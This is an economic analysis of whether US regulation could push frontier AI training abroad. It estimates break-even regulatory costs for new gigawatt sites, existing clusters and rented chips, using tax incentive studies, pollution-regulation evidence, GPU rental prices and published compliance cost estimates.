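Many American states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, including Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that 90% of the investment by companies that received the exemption would not have come to the state without it. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), JLARC put the companies' tax savings at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

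An effect of 90% is far higher than usual for a tax incentive. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies of business incentives in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) and concluded that a typical incentive changes the location decision of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive it. JLARC's figure estimates what companies would have done without the tax break, which nobody can observe, and companies that want to keep the break have a reason to overstate its influence.

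Even so, data centers should be unusually sensitive to sales tax because so much of their cost is equipment. The budget given earlier for a site with 1 GW of IT power includes $26 billion for servers and network equipment. At a sales tax of 6%:

Tax on the first set of equipment = $26B × 0.06 ≈ $1.6B

If the owner replaces the equipment every five years at the same price, the tax comes to about $0.31 billion a year, or almost two thirds of the electricity bill. That is enough to decide between two states if their sites would be ready at the same time. But about three idle months would cost as much in capital as the $1.6 billion tax, so a developer should prefer a taxed site if it opens four months earlier than an untaxed one.

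More than 30 states offer an exemption, so a company that loses one in Virginia can find another in Ohio or Texas. This competition between states affects where in the United States companies build data centers, but gives them little reason to build abroad. Most of JLARC's evidence concerns ordinary cloud data centers. Virginia had seven of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database in November 2026, but none of the five largest.

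### Projects stopped by local opposition

Residents can stop a data center by persuading a council to refuse it land or permission. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked by local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion delayed. The blocked projects equal about 4% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the projects would have taken years to build and some belonged to other companies. Some of the blocked projects may also have failed partly for other reasons.

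When local opposition defeats a project, developers often look for another site nearby. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for an alternative in the same region. Construction continued at its Fairwater campus, a few miles away in Mount Pleasant. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data center called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, on land it had arranged to buy from the county.

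The Caledonia case is the more relevant to frontier training because Microsoft was building one of its largest AI campuses next door. But when the village refused, Microsoft looked for another village and kept the advantages that had drawn it to the region. A statewide rule would prevent such short moves. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) lists a data center moratorium bill that New York legislators introduced that year. Such a moratorium would affect new sites like Lake Mariner, but a developer could still build across the border in Pennsylvania, where Amazon reportedly has part of Project Rainier.

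### How far environmental rules have moved factories

The US Clean Air Act provides unusually good evidence of how regulation affects factories. Since the 1970s, polluting factories have faced stricter rules in counties that fail federal air quality standards than in counties that meet them, so economists can compare the same industry in the same country under different rules.

In *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that the stricter status reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45%. Michael Greenstone estimated in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (2002) that, over 15 years, counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, compared with other counties. He points out that the national loss was probably smaller,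 because some of this production moved to counties with looser rules.

Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) measures moves to other countries by comparing American multinationals with more and less exposure to the stricter counties from 1966 to 1999. Regulation led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The companies did not favor developing countries, where one might expect the loosest rules.

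These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that companies were five times as likely to choose another county as another country, but it is plausible that they chose another county more often. A factory owner who moves to the next county keeps the same suppliers, currency and customers. A data center owner who does so keeps the same export rules and can find similar tenants and lenders. The rules in these studies also varied by county, so companies always had a legal alternative at home. A federal site rule would remove that alternative and could push more construction abroad than Hanna's estimate suggests.

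AI developers can send a finished model anywhere in minutes, while factories have to ship their goods, so a foreign site is more practical for developers in that respect. But a factory that moves abroad can often buy the same machines there, while an American developer may need an export license for its chips. Complying with pollution rules also made up a large part of some factories' costs. How well the comparison with factories holds for a frontier developer depends on how much regulation costs relative to the campus and any delay in opening it.

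## How large a regulatory cost would have to be to move training abroad

A rule gives a developer a financial reason to train abroad if obeying it at home costs more than moving. Both costs depend mostly on how long training is delayed. At a site with 1 GW of IT power, a month of idle capital costs about $0.5 billion, far more than a developer is likely to spend on lawyers and auditors in a year.

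### The break-even formula

A developer pays for a rule in two ways. It spends money on complying, and it may have to wait before it can build or train:

Cost of the rule = compliance spending + months of delay × cost of a month of delay

Moving abroad costs money too. The break-even cost is the regulatory cost at which staying and moving come out equal:

Break-even cost = extra expense of building and running abroad + extra months of waiting there × cost of a month of delay + extra expected losses

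An expected loss is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. For a developer moving training abroad, the main possible losses come from a refused chip license, theft of the weights and an attack on the site. Only the risk beyond what the developer already faces at home counts as a cost of moving.

The regulatory cost should include only what a developer would avoid by moving training abroad. This excludes most duties under the California and EU laws, which would still apply after the move. Any rules in the host country would reduce the saving further.

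A developer would also look for another site in the United States first. If a campus in the next state costs the same but opens three months later, avoiding a state rule costs $1.5 billion, usually less than moving abroad would. The cases below therefore assume a federal rule that applies at every American site. These cases are illustrative, and most of their inputs are assumptions.

Dividing by the cost of a month gives the delay at home that would make moving worthwhile:

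Delay needed = extra months abroad + (extra expense + expected losses − compliance spending) ÷ cost of a month of delay

If building abroad takes longer and costs more, and complying with a rule at home costs little, a developer gains from moving only if the rule would delay it by more than the extra time needed to build abroad.

### A new gigawatt site

Suppose a developer is about to build a site with 1 GW of IT power for $38 billion. Building abroad would cost 10% more and take 12 months longer:

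Break-even cost = $38B × 0.10 + 12 × $0.5B = $9.8B

Compliance spending of $50 million a year for five years comes to $250 million, about a fortieth of the break-even cost. A licensing process would reach the break-even cost if it delayed construction by about 20 months.

The 10% premium may be too high. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of the budget, and a developer can buy them from the same suppliers wherever it builds. If only the $12 billion of construction cost more abroad, it would have to cost almost a third more to add $3.8 billion. More expensive loans could also add $3.8 billion, if the interest rate were two percentage points higher on the full $38 billion for five years.

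The 12-month figure is just as uncertain. The largest data centers open within two years of the first work on empty land, so an extra year would mean that construction abroad takes up to three years. Some foreign sites have grown faster than that. Nusajaya in Malaysia went from 50 MW to 240 MW in about 13 months, although it is much smaller than the site in this example.

The cost of a month's delay could also be much higher or lower than $0.5 billion. If a developer can postpone its chips, only the buildings stand idle, which costs about $67 million a month. At the other extreme, the developer could lose the rental income from its computers. Completed rentals of an H100 were $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 1 GW holds about 1.24 million H100e, which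 would bring in $2.5 billion a month at that price. The lost profit would be smaller, because a customer renting a whole gigawatt would get a discount and the price has to cover electricity and staff.

| Assumptions about the foreign site | Break-even cost | Delay at home that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more expensive, 12 months slower | $9.8B | 20 months |
| 10% more expensive for construction only, 12 months slower | $7.2B | 14 months |
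| 5% more expensive, 6 months slower | $4.9B | 10 months |
| As in the first row, plus a 1% yearly risk of destruction for five years | $11.7B | 23 months |
| Same cost and speed, with the same risk of destruction | $1.9B | 4 months |
| 0.5% more expensive after a subsidy, equally quick | $0.19B | Under two weeks |
| As in the first row, but chips can be postponed | $4.6B | 69 months |
| As in the first row, but a month of delay costs $2.5B | $33.8B | 14 months |

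The delays in the last column leave out compliance spending. When each month of delay costs more, the break-even cost rises, because the developer would also lose money while waiting abroad, but the delay needed to reach it falls. If a foreign site takes 12 months longer and isn't cheaper, it will not attract a developer that faces an 11-month delay at home, however much each month costs.

An ordinary regulation could matter only for the subsidized site. The break-even cost there is $0.19 billion, and five years of compliance at $50 million a year would exceed it, provided that moving ended the obligation. But when the difference is this small, expected losses matter too. If there is a 10% chance that the US government refuses the chip license after the buildings are finished, and a refusal would halve their $12 billion value, the expected loss is $0.6 billion. Including it raises the break-even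 cost to $0.79 billion.

Theft is the hardest loss to estimate. If a developer thinks a stolen model would cost it $10 billion, and that a foreign site makes theft two percentage points more likely, it should add $0.2 billion to the expected cost of that site. Few companies could defend either number, so two developers considering the same subsidized site could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

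### A cluster already in place

A developer with a working 1 GW cluster has already paid for its buildings and would have to leave them behind. It could take the chips along, so a 10% foreign premium applies only to the $12 billion of new construction and adds $1.2 billion. Suppose the old buildings sell for half of what they cost, and the chips are out of use for three months while crews pack, ship and reinstall them. Written off over five years, the $26 billion of computers loses $1.3 billion in value in that time:

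Break-even cost = $1.2B + $6.0B + $1.3B = $8.5B

Shipping, breakage and export licenses would add to this. The total is lower than for a new site because the developer can keep using its chips at home until the foreign buildings are ready.

The break-even cost depends most on the resale price. It would be $14.5 billion if the developer found no buyer and $2.5 billion if the developer got its full $12 billion back. Recent changes of tenant at Abilene and Colossus 1 suggest that an American site with a large power connection is easy to transfer. But a buyer would pay less if the rule that drove out the first owner also applied to the buyer.

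Few developers would ship old chips. If the foreign buildings took two years to finish, chips that were new at the start would have used two-fifths of a five-year life. The developer would do better to put new chips in the new buildings and leave the old ones where they are, which makes this the first case again.

If a rule restricted only training, the developer could also keep earning money from the old cluster by using it to serve users, and would only have to find another place for its training runs. Inference already takes up much of the industry's computing.

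### One run on rented chips

The cheapest way to train abroad is to rent. Suppose a developer wants 200,000 H100e for 100 days, somewhat less computing capacity than GPT-6 Astra's reported 100,000 chips would provide:

200,000 × 24 × 100 = 480 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour this costs $0.96 billion, and a foreign cluster that charged 20% more would add only $0.19 billion. But $2 is too low for late 2026. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the trading platform Ornn put the H100's hourly rental price at $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The $2.74 for completed rentals in October is close to the composite price of $2.82 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The median advertised price in EconoTimes was higher, at $3.53.

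| Price per chip-hour | Basis | Whole run | 20% foreign premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Assumption | $0.96B | $0.19B |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $1.32B | $0.26B |
| $3.28 | Ornn, 7 September 2026 | $1.57B | $0.31B |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $1.69B | $0.34B |

Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Ornn's price for a B200 was $6.75 per hour, or roughly $2.70 per H100e-hour if a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, as the chips at Abilene do.

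At $2.74, the premium of $0.26 billion is less than 3% of the break-even cost for a new site. It is also about as large as a recent one-month change in rental prices, the 22% rise in Ornn's H100 price between August and September. A developer making one such run a year would still pay premiums of about five times the assumed $50 million in compliance costs. But a delay of a few months could outweigh the premium.

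Training abroad adds only the premium to a developer's costs if the developer would have rented at home anyway or has other work for its own cluster. If the rule leaves that cluster idle, the break-even regulatory cost is the full rental price of about $1.6 billion, including the premium. Because chips are scarce, most developers could probably use their own machines for inference in the meantime.

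### Whether enough foreign capacity is for rent

Few clusters of 200,000 H100e exist outside the United States, and most of their owners probably already have tenants. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent GPUs from both hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies in early 2026, and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Newer chips became scarcer still. In the autumn, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing Ornn, said that rental prices had risen 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

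Most of the large foreign leases on record involve Chinese customers. Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These would be enough for the run in this example if they are recent Nvidia chips, though they may be spread over several buildings. The Chinese developer Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. A cluster of 8,000 would have about a tenth of the capacity the example needs.

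American restrictions on China could free some of this capacity for American developers. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told cloud companies to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The instruction, which Nvidia has not confirmed, applies only to new leases. A company in Singapore complained that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Such a company would welcome an American developer looking for a large cluster, and might not charge it a premium.

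Contract length is another obstacle. Cloud companies rent out chips for anywhere from a month to several years, and usually require 25% of the price in advance for terms of three months or more. An owner with 200,000 H100e is unlikely to give up a long-term tenant for a 100-day run. If the developer had to rent the cluster for a year, it would pay $4.8 billion at $2.74 per H100e-hour and would need other uses for the remaining 265 days. A developer with many users could run inference during that time, so a long lease would suit it better than it would suit a company that only wanted to escape a rule.

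### Published estimates of compliance costs

In December 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, the think tank The Future Society estimated the cost of the strictest duties then under discussion for general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. This includes €0.64 million for five people to spend 5.3 months on extra internal testing, €0.41 million for outside evaluation, and €0.36 million for documentation and quality management. The total is 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion such a model would cost in chips, other hardware, energy and a year's wages.

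The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to estimate a low compliance cost, although it assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, which both raised the estimate. It also studied a draft of the law that differs from the final version. But the actual cost would have to be several thousand times its estimate to reach the break-even cost of a new site.

A critic of regulation produced a similarly small estimate. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $395 an hour, a high rate for contract engineers, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from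 language models, and they apply to the bill as it stood in June 2025. New York has since made it more like California's law and reduced the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American owners of very large models or clusters to file quarterly reports. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates from the department's official estimate that the rule would have taken each of 15 companies 333 hours a year. Industry groups called the department's estimate far too low, and an executive at a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

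Official estimates of paperwork costs can be badly wrong. According to Rinehart, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one estimate was as much as $270 million too low. Even if a single developer had to pay that entire amount, it would be less than 3% of $9.8 billion.

One published figure looks much larger. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the EU AI Act, cites studies that put compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. For a $38 billion site, 17% would be $6.5 billion, about two-thirds of the break-even cost. But €400,000 is 17% of about €2.4 million, so the percentage probably applies to small projects. Much of the compliance work is the same for small and large models. In The Future Society's estimates, multiplying the training computation by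 100 raises compliance costs by only about 70%.

The assumed $50 million a year is therefore a high estimate. It is roughly thirty times The Future Society's estimate for a model and would pay 100 people $500,000 each. Illinois' law adds annual audits and a share of the state's administrative costs, which the estimates above don't cover. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The capital cost of an idle 1 GW site reaches $3 million in about four and a half hours.

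*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby's campaign against the Illinois bill. This is consistent with the bill imposing low costs on large developers, though both companies may also have wanted to look responsible, or to see smaller rivals bear the same duties.

### Delay and OpenAI's pauses

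None of the three state laws requires a developer to get a license before starting a training run. The longest delays so far have come from the electricity grid. The central Ohio utility's freeze on new data center requests lasted 28 months, longer than the 20 months in the first case, and Dublin's restrictions lasted longer still. Developers could get around both without leaving the country or region, but a federal permit that took as long to get would be a much stronger reason to leave, because it would apply nationwide.

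Mandatory testing could also delay a model's release. The Future Society's estimate includes the testers' wages for 5.3 months of extra tests but not lost sales, which could be far more expensive if the developer had to finish testing before release. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, describes a company that tests for six months and loses customers to one that tests for three. He wants minimum standards so that careful companies don't face this pressure.

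If tests were required before a model could be sold in a market, moving the computers abroad would not shorten them. Every company selling in that market would face the same wait, so a careful company would lose less to its competitors than it does now. A developer would gain by moving only if the tests were a condition of running chips in a particular country, or if a delay in training left its chips there idle.

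In 2026 OpenAI delayed its training because of safety problems with its agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. AP reported that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models in late September until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

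Leaving a full 1 GW site idle for two weeks would have cost $0.23 billion in capital, a little over 2% of the break-even cost in the first case. The real cost may have been lower, because OpenAI could have used the chips for other work, or higher, if the pause delayed a profitable product. The company accepted weeks of delay at a time of intense competition.

These pauses are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a compulsory delay. OpenAI chose when to stop and could decide when to start again, while a company waiting for a license controls neither. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix the problem, and moving its agents to Malaysia would not have made them less dangerous. The August pauses suggest that a frontier developer can survive a few weeks without part of its training, but they are little help in predicting how it would respond to a delay of 20 months.

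### Costs that add up

A single rule may be cheap, but a developer may face many. At $0.25 billion each over five years, it would take 39 rules to reach $9.8 billion, or eight to reach the $1.9 billion for a foreign site with the same cost and speed but a higher risk of attack.

Compliance costs for different laws overlap because one document can often satisfy several governments. The three state laws already share their main thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois has to identify federal rules at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with those instead of the state's. A developer would still pay to handle differences in wording and deadlines, but probably not the full cost of a new compliance program for each state.

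Whether permit reviews run one after another or at the same time can matter more to a developer than the cost of all the paperwork. Two six-month reviews take a year if the second can't start until the first is finished, but six months if both agencies work at the same time. For a 1 GW site, the difference is worth about $3 billion.

### Fear of stricter rules

A campus lasts much longer than a training run, so its owner has to guess what the rules will be in ten years. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the move from publishing safety plans to having outsiders check them may start a new phase of regulation. A developer might reasonably worry less about the audit than about what a legislature would do with a bad result.

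The same formula can include this fear. Suppose a future ban on large training runs would destroy half the value of a $38 billion campus. The expected loss would reach $9.8 billion only if the developer thought such a ban was about 50 percentage points more likely in the United States than abroad. A difference of 10 points would be enough for the foreign site that is equally cheap and quick but has a higher risk of attack. Developers who expect strict controls could therefore prefer a foreign site even if today's rules cost them almost nothing.

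Rules can also loosen. New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Foreign governments change their rules too, as Johor did when it restricted liquid cooling, and Washington can change the conditions for chips already abroad. A developer that moved to avoid uncertainty about American law would still depend on American export policy, and also on a second government.

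### When staff or headquarters leave

The formula covers one decision by one developer, and regulation could hurt a country's AI industry without moving any computers. The American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, a campaign against the RAISE Act, argues that the law would burden startups most and could push new AI talent out of the state. The concern about startups is somewhat weaker now that the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But engineers and founders can still leave because of how they expect a state to treat them once their companies are larger.

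Bores answers that New York introduced cybersecurity rules for financial companies in 2017 and data security rules for other businesses in 2019, and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". This is a fair reply to the claim that any new rule drives companies away, but it is less useful for judging rules that a company could escape by moving, because the 2019 law applies to any business that handles New Yorkers' information, wherever it is based.

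Even if employees move abroad, the computers may stay, because researchers can work far from their cluster. The United States would lose the departing employees' taxes and the companies they start later. A new company abroad would have no American cluster to abandon, but it could rent one, as G42 did in California to train Jais.

Moving a developer's headquarters would make it harder to train in some countries. An American developer that moved to Singapore to escape regulation could lose its exemption from the November 2026 license requirement and have to wait for the US government's permission to fill a data center there.
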